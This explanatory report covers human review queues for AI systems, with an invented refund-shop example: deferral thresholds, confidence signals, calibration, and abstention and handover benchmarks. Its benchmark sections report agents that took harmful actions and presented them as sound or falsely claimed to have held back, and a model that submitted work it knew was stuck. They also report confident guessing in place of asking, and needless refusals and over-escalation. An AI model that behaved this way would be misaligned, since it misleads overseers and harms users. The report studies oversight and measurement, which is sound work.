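# Human review queues for AI systems: what they reveal about failures and which tasks to automate

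## What is a human review queue, and what does it record?

A human review queue is the set of cases that an AI system has passed to people for a decision, together with a record of their decisions. Systems that moderate images, read scanned forms, answer customers or write software use such queues. A case may go to a person because the model refused it, because the model seemed unsure, or because a rule marked the case as risky. Escalation means sending a case to a human reviewer instead of letting the system's output take effect. A released case is one whose output took effect without human review.

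A review queue's record of the outputs people had to correct is evidence of where the system fails, and organisations use it to decide which work needs less checking. How useful this evidence is depends on how cases entered the queue and what people recorded about them.

### One case, from arrival to verdict

An online shop uses a language model to handle refund requests. (The shop and all its figures are invented.) A customer writes that a lamp arrived cracked and attaches a photo. The refund assistant (the model plus the software that connects it to the shop's orders) looks up the order and drafts a refusal because the crack looks like wear. The draft comes with a score that serves as a confidence signal, meaning any number or behaviour of the system that people take to show how likely its output is to be right. The shop's deferral rule uses the confidence signal and the stakes to determine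 whether to escalate a case. This score is below the rule's cut-off, so the draft goes to a reviewer before the customer gets a reply.

The reviewer sees that the lamp arrived only the day before, rejects the draft refusal and approves the refund. This adds one entry to the log. If the refusal had scored higher, the shop would have sent it to the customer without review. A wrong output released this way is called a silent error.

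A reviewer's verdict depends a good deal on what the screen shows. *Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps* (2026), a paper on AI agents (models that take actions through software tools) that run computer networks, proposes a fixed bundle instead of a chat transcript: the proposed change, its preconditions, the checks already completed, a plan for a limited trial, the conditions for undoing the change, and pointers to the evidence. Staff can archive this bundle and replay it later. Without it, a bad verdict is hard to interpret. As Jarmak (2026) points out in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, a reviewer can look ineffective when the interface hid the evidence needed for a judgment.

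### How cases get in

The lamp entered the queue because the model's confidence was low, which is probably the most familiar route. Amazon's cloud business, AWS, built a service around it, Amazon Augmented AI (A2I), which sends machine predictions to human reviewers. AWS's *Using Amazon Augmented AI for Human Review* gives the example of scanned mortgage applications, which can need human review because of a poor scan or bad handwriting. AWS closed the service to new customers on 30 July 2026, but existing customers can still use it.

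In a refusal, the model declines to answer, or it fails partway and stops. OpenAI's *A practical guide to building agents* treats the ability to halt and hand control back to the user as part of what makes something an agent. Refusals complicate error counts because there may be no proposed output for the reviewer to accept or reject.

The model may also ask a person a question. *What Did the Agent Actually Do?* (2026) describes a design for long tasks in which the agent must ask the user about any unresolved choice with real consequences before it starts work that depends on the answer. However, some questions, such as a request for a missing password, are not evidence that the model would have got the work wrong. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined why Claude Code, the company's programming agent, stops during a task. The agent was offering the user a choice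 between approaches in 35% of stops, clarifying a vague or incomplete request in 13%, and asking for missing credentials or access in 12%. These shares are rough because Claude classified the stops.

Rules based on stakes apply regardless of how confident the model is. Large refunds are a common example. BABL AI's *OpenAI Releases Practical Guide to Building LLM Agents for Real-World Workflows*, summarizing OpenAI's advice, lists them among the high-risk decisions that an agent should pass to a person. AWS's *AGENTREL02-BP05 Establish tiered human oversight and approval workflows* sorts actions into three tiers by impact and reversibility. Low-risk, reversible actions run on their own, medium-risk actions run while an operator is notified, and high-risk or irreversible actions wait for explicit approval. The middle tier is not review, because a notice alone does not produce a verdict.

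In practice, organisations combine these triggers. In *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), the agent escalates if its estimated chance of success is below a threshold, the action is irreversible, or the cost exceeds what the agent may spend on its own. A case can meet several of these conditions at once, so a log that allows only one reason per case will omit the others.

Complaints add cases to the queue after the system has released its output. For example, when the assistant refuses a customer's claim and the customer writes again, a person reads the complaint. The same reviewers handle these cases and often record them in the same log as escalations, although they aren't strictly escalations because the output has already taken effect.

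A2I can send reviewers a random sample of predictions as well as the doubtful ones. A random audit is a review of released cases chosen at random, regardless of the system's confidence. The log has to mark these cases as random picks because nobody suspected a problem with them.

### Before, during or after the action

The shop's reviewer decided before the customer got an answer. *Externalization in LLM Agents* (Zhou, Chai and colleagues, 2026), a review of the software built around language models, describes three common patterns of human review. In the first, which the shop used, the agent pauses before a consequential step and waits for confirmation. In the second, the agent acts first and people inspect the result. In the third, it runs alone until a risk signal, such as sensitive data or an irreversible operation, makes it halt and ask for human input.

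Approval before an action offers the most protection, provided that a rejection stops the action. Jarmak warns that an advisory review can record a rejection without blocking the action. Approval also needs a plan for absent reviewers. AWS advises a time limit, after which the request moves to a second reviewer or the system falls back on a safe default. A log that records this default as a human decision will mislead its readers.

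Reviewing actions after they happen scales further than reviewing them beforehand, but it catches problems later. Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues (2026), in *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies*, collected what AI developers have published about checks on their own internal agents. At Anthropic, automated monitors flag roughly 100,000 transcripts a week, or one or two in every thousand. After further automated filtering and summarising, people review about 50 of those flagged. Pistillo and colleagues infer that people look at about 0.0001% of agent activity or less. This estimate relies on figures the company reported voluntarily, but even a large error would leave the human share tiny.

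Intervention during the action falls between the two. Partnership on AI, a non-profit, uses the term "real-time failure detection" for automated monitoring that flags anomalies as an agent works, then either halts the agent or calls in a person. Users can also step in unprompted. Anthropic found that people new to Claude Code interrupt it in about 5% of turns (a turn is one stretch of work between the user's messages) and experienced users in about 9%. As users gain experience, the share of sessions in which they let every action through without manual approval also rises, from roughly 20% to over 40%. Anthropic interprets the two trends as a shift from approving each step to watching and stepping in. That is plausible, but the interruption rate doesn't measure how many errors users missed.

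Not every interruption is a correction, so counting them all as errors would overstate the agent's failures. In about 32% of interruptions, the user supplied missing technical context or corrected the agent. In 17%, the user interrupted because the agent was slow, hanging or doing too much, and in 7% because the user had enough help to continue alone.

### What a useful log holds

| Field | What it holds | What it makes possible |
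|---|---|---|
| Input | The request and attachments, as the model received them | Running the same case on a later model |
| Proposed output | The system's draft, kept apart from the final decision | Seeing what the reviewer changed |
| Reason for escalation | Every trigger that applied, or a mark for random selection | Separating suspected cases from random ones |
| Confidence | The confidence signal at the time | Checking whether low scores go with wrong outputs |
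| Model version | The model and the instructions it ran under | Telling old failures from current ones |
| Verdict | Accepted, changed or rejected, and why | Counting errors and sorting them by kind |
| Reviewer | A stable identifier | Comparing reviewers on similar cases |
| Time spent | Active working time on the case | Spotting verdicts too quick to rest on a reading |
| Later outcome | A complaint, a reversed payment, a returned item | Checking the verdict itself |

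Most of these fields exist in real systems. AWS's *Amazon A2I Output Data* documents the file that A2I saves after each review. One sample entry concerns an image that the model had labelled "Suggestive" with 96.7% confidence. The operator had requested review whenever confidence in that label fell below 98%, so the image went to a person. The entry holds the original request, the model's full response and version number, each escalation condition marked true or false, the reviewer's answer and the reviewer's identifier. A2I can also record when the reviewer accepted and submitted the task and how long they actively worked on it, which was 40.5 seconds in one example.

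None of the fields AWS lists for the A2I log records later outcomes, so an operator who wants to know whether the reviewer was right has to match the log against complaints or payments kept elsewhere. In image moderation, the answer field stores only positive responses. If the reviewer selects "No content", A2I leaves that response out, and an analyst has to infer the verdict from the missing answer. For custom tasks, the log contains whatever input the operator chose to send. AWS's example, a correction to an automatic transcript, includes the original words and the audio position but no confidence score or model version.

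Regulation alone does not ensure that operators record everything in the table. The EU AI Act's *Article 12* requires high-risk AI systems to record events automatically, from 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 depending on the category. It specifies minimum contents only for remote biometric identification, where the log must identify the people who verified a result. For other systems, the law states the purposes of logging but does not prescribe a format or particular fields, according to Help Net Security's *What the EU AI Act requires for AI agent logging*. Operators must keep the logs for at least six months, so an outcome discovered in month eight may no longer have a log entry to match it to.

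### Catching errors and learning from them

A human review queue lets people stop a wrong output in the case at hand, and it builds a record from which they can learn where the system goes wrong. AWS advertises A2I for both purposes, saying that people can step in when a model's confidence is low and can audit its predictions continuously. Zhou and colleagues describe a similar split in how agents' wider logs are used. Staff use the logs to debug, audit and reconstruct incidents, and the software can feed them back into the agent, for instance by marking a stored procedure for revision after repeated failures.

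A reviewer can correct an error without leaving a useful record of it. If the reviewer types the right answer over the draft and moves on, the customer with the cracked lamp still gets the refund, but the shop loses the evidence of the error. Writing down a reason takes time, and the next customer is waiting.

The way cases are selected distorts a review queue's record more than reviewers' haste does. A queue built to catch errors should hold the cases most likely to be wrong, and the better it does this, the less it represents the system's work as a whole. Automated filters narrow the queue further. AWS recommends that software remove outputs that break set policies before any reviewer sees them, so that people can focus on ambiguous cases. This is a sensible use of reviewers' time, but the filtered failures never reach the human record, so anyone studying the system also needs the filter's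 log.

The UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), tells organisations in *Human review* to log each time a reviewer overrides an AI decision, with the reasons. The guidance separately asks for a documented sampling method, a sample size and a target accuracy when people test the system's accuracy. A list of overrides alone would not be enough to measure accuracy, because it leaves out the number of cases in which the reviewer agreed.

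### The refund assistant in figures

The invented shop receives 10,000 refund requests a month and divides them into three task families. A task family is a group of similar cases for which the shop makes one decision about review. In lost-parcel requests, the customer says nothing arrived. Damaged-goods requests, like the one about the lamp, depend on photos. In disputed subscriptions, the customer contests a recurring charge. The reviewer receives every escalated case with a proposed decision attached, before the customer gets a reply.

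| Task family | Requests | Escalated | Released | Overturned | Escalation rate | Overturn rate |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Lost parcels | 5,000 | 400 | 4,600 | 40 | 8% | 10% |
| Damaged goods | 3,000 | 900 | 2,100 | 360 | 30% | 40% |
| Disputed subscriptions | 2,000 | 700 | 1,300 | 100 | 35% | 14.3% |
| All requests | 10,000 | 2,000 | 8,000 | 500 | 20% | 25% |

The escalation rate is the share of all cases that the system sends to reviewers. For the whole shop it is 2,000 ÷ 10,000, or 20%. The overturn rate is the share of reviewed cases in which the reviewer rejects or changes the system's output. For the whole shop it is 500 ÷ 2,000, or 25%. The 40% overturn rate for damaged goods is 360 of the 900 cases that people reviewed, not of all 3,000 requests in that family.

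Each review costs the shop 4 euros, which comes to 8,000 euros a month for the 2,000 escalated cases. A wrong decision costs 50 euros. The log has no verdicts on the 8,000 released cases.

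## How does a system choose which cases to send to a person, and how well does it choose?

The shop's deferral rule sends 2,000 of its 10,000 monthly requests to a reviewer. The right cut-off depends on what a review costs and what a wrong decision costs, both of which the shop already knows. It also depends on how closely the confidence signal tracks the assistant's mistakes, which is much harder to find out.

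### When a review is worth its price

If the shop releases a draft, it may have to pay for a wrong decision. If it escalates the draft, it certainly has to pay for a review. Let *p* be the probability that the draft is wrong, *L* the cost of a wrong decision and *c* the cost of a review. Releasing the draft costs *p* × *L* on average, so escalation is cheaper when

*p* × *L* > *c*, or equivalently *p* > *c* ÷ *L*.

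If a review costs 4 euros and a mistake costs 50, the threshold for sending a draft to review is an error probability of 4 ÷ 50, or 8%. Releasing a draft with a 5% chance of being wrong costs 2.50 euros on average, which is less than a review. At 20%, releasing it costs 10 euros on average, so a review saves 6 euros.

The rule goes back to C. K. Chow, who worked out in 1970 when a pattern-recognition system should decline to classify a case. *Act or Escalate?* (DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju, 2026) applies it to language models and states it in terms of confidence. The model should act alone only if its probability of being right is at least 1 − *c* ÷ *L*, which is 92% for the shop. The paper proves that this cut-off gives the lowest expected cost if the model's probabilities are accurate.

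If the reviewer is not perfect but gets 2% of cases wrong, an escalated case costs 4 euros plus 2% of 50, or 5 euros, and the threshold rises to 5 ÷ 50, or 10%. *Knowing When to Ask for Help* (Shaikh, 2026) derives the general formula for a small language model that can pass its work to a larger, fallible one. The small model should hand over a case when its confidence is below *q* − *c* ÷ *L*, where *q* is the probability that the second decision-maker is right, *c* is the cost of escalating and *L* is the cost of an error. For the shop, this is 0.98 − 0.08, or 90% confidence, which is equivalent to the 10% chance of error above.

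The rule applies to each case, so an average over a family of cases can mislead. If the reviewer's verdicts are right, the 400 lost-parcel reviews cost 1,600 euros and prevented 40 wrong decisions that would have cost 2,000 euros, a net gain of 400 euros. But if nearly all 40 errors were among the 200 lowest-scoring drafts, reviewing the other 200 lost money.

The costs of errors and reviews also vary. If a wrong decision cost 500 euros, the threshold would drop to 0.8%, and few confidence signals are accurate enough to tell a 0.5% risk from a 1% risk. This is a good reason to use a fixed rule to escalate cases where an error would be expensive, whatever their score. Reviews also cost more when reviewers are overloaded, so some operators might raise the threshold as the backlog grows.

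Most deferral rules wait for a finished output. Shaikh's model can hand over partway through, which avoids finishing a hopeless attempt, but waiting longer gives more evidence about whether the attempt will succeed. In a trial with two coding models, one about five times the size of the other, handing over partway did better than checking finished answers at the same cost. The signal also separated successes from failures better as the work went on. The trial tested only one pair of models, was reported in a single-author preprint, and supported only two of Shaikh's three preregistered predictions.

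### Sending the case to whoever will do better

Chow's rule needs only the model's chance of error, because it treats the reviewer as equally reliable on every case. Real reviewers find some cases easy and others nearly as hard as the model does. David Madras and colleagues in 2018, and Hussein Mozannar and David Sontag in 2020, developed learning to defer, in which a system also learns where the human is better than the model. *Consistent Learning-to-Defer with Expert-Conditional Advice* (Montreuil, Montreuil and colleagues, 2026) gives the general decision rule. For each possible decision-maker, the system adds the expected loss from their errors on this particular input to the fee for consulting them, then chooses the one with the lowest total.

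At the shop's prices, this means escalating when the model's chance of error exceeds the reviewer's by more than 8 percentage points. Suppose two drafts each have a 15% chance of being wrong, so that releasing either one costs 7.50 euros on average. The first depends on a delivery date that the reviewer can look up, and the reviewer would err in only 2% of such cases. Review would cost 4 euros plus 1 euro in expected errors, so the shop should send the draft to the reviewer. The second depends on a hairline crack in a blurred photo, where the reviewer would err 12% of the time. Review would cost 4 euros plus 6 euros in expected errors, so the shop should release the draft. A rule based only on the model's uncertainty would treat both drafts the same way.

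Releasing a draft with a 15% chance of error is uncomfortable, and getting a second photo might be better than either releasing the draft or sending it to a person. Montreuil and colleagues extend the method so that the system chooses both who decides and what extra information that person or model receives, with a penalty for each. A person or model that would do worse unaided can become the best choice if the information reduces the expected loss by more than the penalty for obtaining it.

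Training such a system takes a lot of data. In *Budgeted Multiple-Expert Deferral*, DeSalvo, Mohri and colleagues (2025) point out that standard methods need every decision-maker's output on every training case. They distinguish single-stage training, which fits the predictor and the deferral rule together, from two-stage training, which keeps the predictor fixed and learns only where to send each case. An organization that rents its language model would normally need two-stage training.

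Their own method consults at most one decision-maker per training case, and does so more often where the candidate rules still disagree. It matched the accuracy of standard training with fewer than 40% of the consultations. But the method assumes the right answer to every training case is already known. The shop has verdicts on only the 2,000 cases it escalated, and those verdicts may be wrong.

### Where the confidence signal comes from

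All these rules need a probability of error for the case at hand. Software around a language model can estimate one in several ways.

**Token probabilities.** A language model writes by assigning a probability to each possible next token (a word or part of one). If one token has nearly all the probability at each step, the model had few close alternatives. Common measures of uncertainty are entropy, which is high when the probability is spread over many tokens, and the gap between the probabilities of the two most likely tokens. These measures take very little computation, but they partly reflect uncertainty about wording. For example, the assistant may give similar probabilities to "unfortunately" and "we regret" when both begin the same refusal.

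The software can measure **agreement among repeated answers** by running the same request several times and counting how often the answers match. A refined version, semantic entropy, groups the answers by meaning before it measures their spread, so two differently worded refusals count as the same answer. Ten runs cost about ten times as much as one. This method misses errors when a misleading photo produces the same wrong answer every time.

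To get a model's **stated confidence**, the software asks it how likely its answer is to be right. This works even if the supplier doesn't reveal token probabilities. The evidence on its quality is mixed. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju cite earlier work in which stated confidence beat token probabilities in some settings. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) cites several studies that found it performed and generalised poorly.

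A **trained checker** is a second model that learns to predict errors from past cases with known outcomes. It can use the first model's finished draft or its internal activity. A checker that uses internal activity is called a probe. Shaikh recommends passing raw signals such as entropy through a learned step like this, because an answer with low entropy can still be wrong.

**The model's own decision to stop and ask** is a signal with only two values, and training has already fixed the cut-off between them. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) estimates this cut-off for Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google. The model could decline any question and was not told how sure it had to be to answer. Over 1,000 trials, it tended to answer unless its confidence fell below about 38.6%. Its confidence did predict its errors, but the built-in cut-off was far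 below the 92% that the shop's prices would require.

An operator can use a model's signals without letting the model make the final decision. In the customer-service agent that *Evidence-in-the-Loop* (2026) describes, the model's signals are used only to propose a handoff to a person. Fixed rules then determine whether the handoff happens, based on counts of earlier clarifications and handoff requests. The counts reset when the conversation changes subject, so that an old difficulty doesn't trigger a new handoff.

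### Calibration and discrimination

A confidence signal is calibrated if its numbers match how often the system is right. For example, nine in ten of the drafts that score 90% should be correct. The signal discriminates if correct drafts get higher scores than wrong ones. A signal can have either property without the other.

Suppose the shop tests three signals on 100 drafts, 80 of them right and 20 wrong. It releases every draft that scores at least 92% and sends the rest to the reviewer, who corrects every wrong one.

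| Signal | Scores | Calibrated? | Discriminates? | Escalated | Silent errors | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| A | 80% for every draft | Yes | No | 100 | 0 | €400 |
| B | 99% for the 80 right drafts, 95% for the 20 wrong ones | No | Perfectly | 0 | 20 | €1,000 |
| C | 95% for 80 drafts (76 right), 20% for the other 20 (4 right) | Yes | Largely | 20 | 4 | €280 |

Signal B gives the worst result at this cut-off, but it is the most useful of the three. If the shop moves the cut-off to 97%, only the 20 wrong drafts go to the reviewer and the cost falls to 80 euros. No cut-off can separate wrong drafts from correct ones using signal A, because it gives every draft the same score. Poor calibration is therefore usually easier to fix than poor discrimination, although the shop needs cases with known answers to tell that 97% is the right cut-off.

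Even a small bias in the confidence signal costs money. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju show that overstated confidence has the same effect as a lower cut-off. If the shop's signal is 5 points too high, a draft that scores 92% is right only 87% of the time. Releasing that draft costs 6.50 euros on average, while reviewing it costs 4 euros.

A model's calibration can look good overall even when it greatly underestimates its accuracy on some cases and overestimates it on others. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju inferred OpenAI's GPT-5-mini's estimate of its own accuracy from how often it escalated. The estimate averaged 80%, close to its actual accuracy of 78%. But in individual groups of cases, it ranged from 38 percentage points too low, on loan applications, to 27 points too high, on abusive comments. A shop that checked calibration only across all its requests could miss similar opposite errors on lost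 parcels and damaged goods.

### The risk-coverage curve

An operator choosing a confidence cut-off can use the risk-coverage curve to compare the results of all the options. Coverage is the share of cases the system releases, and risk is the error rate among those cases. The curve plots risk against coverage as the system releases cases in order of confidence, from highest to lowest.

With signal A, the curve is flat because every selection of drafts has an expected error rate of 20%. With signal B, risk stays at zero until coverage reaches 80%, then rises to 20% as the wrong drafts are added. With signal C, risk is 5% at 80% coverage. The curve depends only on the order of the scores, so it measures discrimination but not calibration.

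Coverage is the share of cases the system does not escalate. The shop's coverage is 80% overall, with 92% for lost parcels, 70% for damaged goods and 65% for disputed subscriptions. The shop can't tell the risk at any of these coverage levels, because its log has no verdicts on released cases. A supplier may show a good curve from a test set with known answers, but the curve for the shop's own requests could have a different shape.

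### Why the model refused

Refusals reach the review queue for different reasons, but the log often records them all the same way. A shop's assistant may be unable to do the task, for example because it can't make out a faint crack in a photo. It may lack information, such as an order number. Or the shop may have forbidden it to handle the subject, such as a customer's threat to sue. Only the first two reasons show that the system couldn't handle the case. In the third, the assistant followed a rule as intended, and a better model would have to refuse too.

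A question that lacks necessary information needs a different remedy from one the system is unable to answer. Kirichenko and colleagues give the example of a dog owner who asks how much of a drug to give when the prescription is 5 mg per kilogram of body weight. Nobody can answer without the dog's weight. Passing the question to a reviewer only adds a step, because the reviewer has to ask the owner too.

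Models notice some of these reasons much more easily than others. *AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on pairs of nearly identical tasks, one that the agent should carry out and one in which a single change gives it reason to decline or ask. The agents handled both tasks correctly in 61% of pairs where the change removed or broke a tool, 46% where an action's consequences were out of proportion, 40% where information was missing, ambiguous or in conflict, and 33% where the instructions contradicted each other. A queue made up of such refusals would therefore overrepresent broken tools and underrepresent unclear requests.

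A model may also refuse a case that it could have handled. Each needless refusal costs the shop 4 euros and makes the task look harder than it is. Reviewers can expose some of these refusals by recording what information they had to add. If they repeatedly decide refused cases from the order and the photo alone, the assistant had all the information it needed.

### Do models decline when they should?

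In 2025, Kirichenko and colleagues at Meta built a test of abstention from 20 datasets. It includes more than 35,000 questions that have no definite answer, because the answer is unknown, the question rests on a false premise, details are missing, the facts may have changed, the matter is subjective or the user's intention is unclear. They ran 20 models of the GPT-4o and o1 generation on the test and used another language model to judge whether each response was an abstention. The judge agreed with human labels 88% of the time.

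Larger models were hardly better than smaller ones at declining to answer. Two models with extra training in step-by-step reasoning abstained 24% less, on average, than the versions without it. They often made up the missing detail, even when their written reasoning contained doubts. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) reports a similar mismatch in reasoning models, which had internal signs that a problem was unsolvable but did not indicate this in their answers.

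The pattern has also appeared in newer models. *The Yes-Man Syndrome* (2026) tested six models that plan a robot's actions from a picture and an instruction, using 6,069 such pairs. Abstention rates ranged from 9.2% for Qwen 3.5 27B to 39.0% for Gemini 2.5 Flash. The models detected objects missing from the scene much more often (41.3%) than instructions that could refer to several objects (2.6%). Within OpenAI's GPT-5.4 family, more reasoning effort again meant less abstention.

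A model that declines every question never gives a wrong answer, so a higher abstention rate isn't necessarily better. Wilcox, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Arctic Questions, Missing Answers*, accounted for this by asking each question in two forms. They wrote 194 multiple-choice questions from research on the Arctic, each with an option to abstain. One form included the right answer, and the other replaced it with a wrong one. Eight recent models answered both forms three times.

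| Model | Abstained, right answer listed | Abstained, right answer removed | Difference (points) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| ChatGPT 5.6 Terra | 0.0% | 1.5% | 1.5 |
| ChatGPT 5.6 Sol | 0.2% | 2.1% | 1.9 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 6.4% | 10.3% | 3.9 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 36.1% | 46.9% | 10.8 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 41.3% | 47.5% | 6.2 |
| ChatGPT Astra | 63.0% | 74.1% | 11.1 |

Removing the right answer raised abstention by an average of only 5.05 points across all eight models. After correction for multiple comparisons, the change was statistically significant only for Claude Fable 5.1 and ChatGPT Astra. How often a model abstained depended far more on the model than on whether a right answer was available.

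Wilcox and colleagues count every abstention in the first column as false, which is probably too harsh. Abstaining is reasonable when a model would otherwise have to guess, even if the right answer is listed. With the right answer listed, ChatGPT 5.6 Terra always answered and, by an estimate from their results, was right about half the time. ChatGPT Astra answered only 37% of the time, but an estimated nine in ten of those answers were right. Astra's abstentions seem to have matched the limits of its knowledge fairly well, though removing the right answer from the list had only a weak effect on how often it abstained. The test can't show how many abstentions were needless, because nobody made the model answer the questions it had declined. Experts also didn't check the machine-written questions.

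### Do agents hand over when they should?

An agent can do damage before it finds a reason to stop. Liu and colleagues therefore tested 17 models on 263 pairs of tasks in simulated workplaces, with tools to read, check or change records. The software recorded whether the agent took the critical action, and a language model judged whether the agent declined or asked for clarification in its final message.

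The best agent, running Gemini 3.1 Pro, got both tasks right in 59.5% of pairs, and Claude Opus 4.7 did so in 59.4%. Across all models, accuracy was 80.6% on tasks the agent should carry out and 59.1% on tasks it should not. The two skills were almost unrelated, and a model that completed a task was, if anything, slightly less likely to decline the altered version. Agents declined about as often when the task would change records (63.0%) as when it only required a report (62.0%).

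Timing caused some of the worst failures. Seven models cancelled a customer's flight before they noticed that the instructions for rebooking it were contradictory. In tasks where the warning appeared only during the work, 74% of the failures came after the agent had received the warning from one of its tools. The agents had usually found the evidence, so their main difficulty seems to have been acting on it.

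In *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026) let agents ask a simulated colleague questions while working on 300 tasks, half in software engineering and half in writing database queries. Each task contains three to five gaps that make success practically impossible without help. The colleague was a language model that revealed the missing detail only if the question was relevant. The success rates below count a task as solved if any of three attempts succeeded.

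| Model | Task type | Solved with full information | Solved when it had to ask | Gaps it asked about | Questions that were relevant |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Database | 90.7% | 39.3% | 61.2% | 54.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Database | 88.7% | 35.3% | 59.2% | 35.6% |
| GPT-5.4 | Database | 86.0% | 17.3% | 22.7% | 54.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Software | 69.1% | 9.4% | 34.6% | 26.3% |
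| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Software | 84.7% | 5.3% | 36.2% | 47.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | Software | 67.3% | 1.3% | 27.0% | 52.3% |

The fall in success rates overstates how badly the agents judged any single gap, because they had to find every gap to pass. The last two columns are closer to what a review queue would receive. GPT-5.4 rarely asked, so most of the gaps in its tasks would never have reached a person. On database tasks, Gemini asked about many more gaps, but nearly two thirds of its questions were irrelevant. In 45% of the failures that Trinh and colleagues classed as alignment failures, Claude stated in its reasoning that it was stuck but submitted its work anyway.

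Many gaps become visible only once work begins. When Claude Opus 4.6 could read the database task but not open the database, the share of gaps it asked about fell from 61% to 11%. A deferral rule based only on the incoming request would miss most such cases. In the shop, the assistant might have to open the order to discover that two lamps were delivered and the customer hasn't said which one broke.

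### Where models draw the line, and whether it can be moved

The tests so far measure whether a model stops when it has a specific reason to. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju instead studied routine decisions under ordinary uncertainty. They used records of human choices about hotel bookings, loans, abusive comments and films, and added a fifth set of ethical dilemmas as a check. Eight models each made a prediction, usually with a note on how accurate a simple statistical rule was for that kind of case. Each model then chose whether to act on its prediction or escalate it.

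The researchers estimated the prediction accuracy at which each model would escalate half the time. This threshold was 53% for GPT-5-mini, 91% for its smaller relative GPT-5-nano, and above 100% for Llama 3.3 70B, which means that Llama tended to escalate even when the prediction was sure to be right. Neither size nor model family predicted the threshold. At the shop's prices, the ideal threshold is 92%, so GPT-5-nano would be close to it. GPT-5-mini would release many drafts that were almost as likely to be wrong as right, at an average cost of more than 20 euros each. If the shop switched from GPT-5-nano to GPT-5-mini, its escalation rate could drop sharply with no improvement in accuracy.

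Operators can shift this behaviour to some extent. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju told the models that a wrong action was four times as bad as an escalation, so a model should act only when it is more than 75% likely to be right. For a small Qwen model, this information alone raised the share of correct choices between acting and escalating from 62.0% to only 63.9%. With extended reasoning alone the share was 61.9%, but with both it was 78.8%. GPT-5-mini went from 64.7% to 87.1% with both.

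Training the Qwen model to write out the cost calculation worked better still. It then chose correctly in practically every case, including on film choices that weren't in its training. However, the prompt had supplied the probability of being right. Without it, the model made up a figure and its score fell to about 84%. The training had taught the model Chow's arithmetic, but an operator would still have to find the probability.

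Trinh and colleagues trained a 32-billion-parameter model to recognise gaps by rewarding each relevant question and penalising irrelevant or repeated ones. The model then found more gaps, asked better questions and solved more tasks. Training on database work also helped with software work, and vice versa, so the skill seems at least partly general.

### How often are models confidently wrong?

The most serious failure for a review queue is a case where the model should have stopped but carried on, because no reviewer will see it unless another rule flags it. Recent tests report very different rates of this failure.

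| Test | Reason to stop | How often the model carried on |
|---|---|---|
| Wilcox and colleagues | No right answer among the options | 25.9% to 98.5% of responses, depending on the model |
| Liu and colleagues | A fault in the request, tools or records | 22.3% of runs |
| *The Yes-Man Syndrome* | An instruction the robot should not carry out as given | 61.0% to 90.8% of tasks, depending on the model |
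| Trinh and colleagues, database tasks | A gap that only a person could fill | 38.8% to 86.0% of gaps, depending on the model |
| Trinh and colleagues, software tasks | A gap that only a person could fill | 63.8% to 76.5% of gaps, depending on the model |

The 22.3% in the trial by Liu and colleagues has two parts. In 19.7% of runs, the agent did what it shouldn't have and presented the result as sound. In another 2.6%, it acted and then claimed to have held back. In a further 17.8%, outside that total, the agent took no harmful action but didn't decline or ask for help either, so no request reached the queue.

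All these tests use cases that researchers built to give the model a reason to stop, so the rates don't describe ordinary work. On the routine decisions that DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju studied, models were right 75% to 80% of the time on average, but their behaviour implied an expected accuracy of 76% to 97%. They were overconfident in 201 (66%) of the 304 combinations of model and case type.

A shop can use the paired design to measure its own assistant. It could take real requests that the assistant handled well, remove one necessary fact from a copy of each, run both versions, and count how many altered copies and how many originals reach the reviewer.

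## What do review logs show about where a system fails?

Tests of abstention and handover measure how a model behaves when a researcher has built a reason to stop into the task. An operator also needs to know which of its own tasks go wrong, and its review log is the easiest evidence to get. But raw counts from the log are misleading, because the largest task usually produces the most corrections even if the system is good at it, and a cautious deferral rule can make an easy task look hard.

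### From single verdicts to kinds of failure

An analyst starts by grouping the cases into task families. The families must be based on something the shop knows when a request arrives, so that the analyst can count the released cases in each family as well as the reviewed ones. "Requests with a misleading photo" would not work as a family because only a reviewer can tell that a photo misled the assistant, so nobody knows how many such requests the system released.

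The next step is to divide each family's corrections by all its cases. For the invented refund assistant, this gives the last column below.

| Task family | Share of requests | Share of escalations | Share of overturns | Overturns per 100 requests |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Lost parcels | 50% | 20% | 8% | 0.8 |
| Damaged goods | 30% | 45% | 72% | 12 |
| Disputed subscriptions | 20% | 35% | 20% | 5 |

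If the reviewers' verdicts are right, the last column is a minimum for each family's error rate, because it doesn't count any errors among the released requests. The shop can also use it to avoid mistaking higher volume for worse performance. If lost-parcel requests doubled in December and nothing else changed, overturns in that family would rise from 40 to 80, but the rate in the last column would stay the same.

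Rates show where a system fails but not how. To show how, the reviewer has to record a reason, ideally noting both what was wrong with the draft and what information settled the case. With the cracked lamp, the assistant took the crack for wear, and the delivery date settled the case. The first answer traces the error to the photos, and the second suggests a simple fix, which is to make the assistant check the damage against the delivery date.

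Suppose reviewers attribute 270 of the 360 overturned drafts on damaged goods to a misread photo, but the delivery date alone was enough to decide 120 of those 270 cases. The shop might then prevent up to 120 wrong drafts a month without a better image model. A log with only one field for the reason would probably not have shown this.

Reviewers can pick reasons from a fixed list or write their own. Picking from a list is quick, but it only captures problems that the list's designer expected. Free text also reveals unexpected problems, but someone then has to group similar reasons. A language model can do the first pass. In Anthropic's study of Claude Code, Claude analysed each stop together with the surrounding session and grouped related reasons. Staff then merged some similar groups and edited their names.

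The last step is to check the clusters on new cases, because those found in one month's cases may be accidents of that month. If 40 groups of 20 reviewed cases all have a true overturn rate of 25%, one or two will probably show a rate of 45% or more by chance alone, and an analyst looking for weak spots could mistake them for real ones. The size of a small cluster also varies by chance. One with 12 cases this month could easily have anywhere from 5 to 19 next month with no change in the system.

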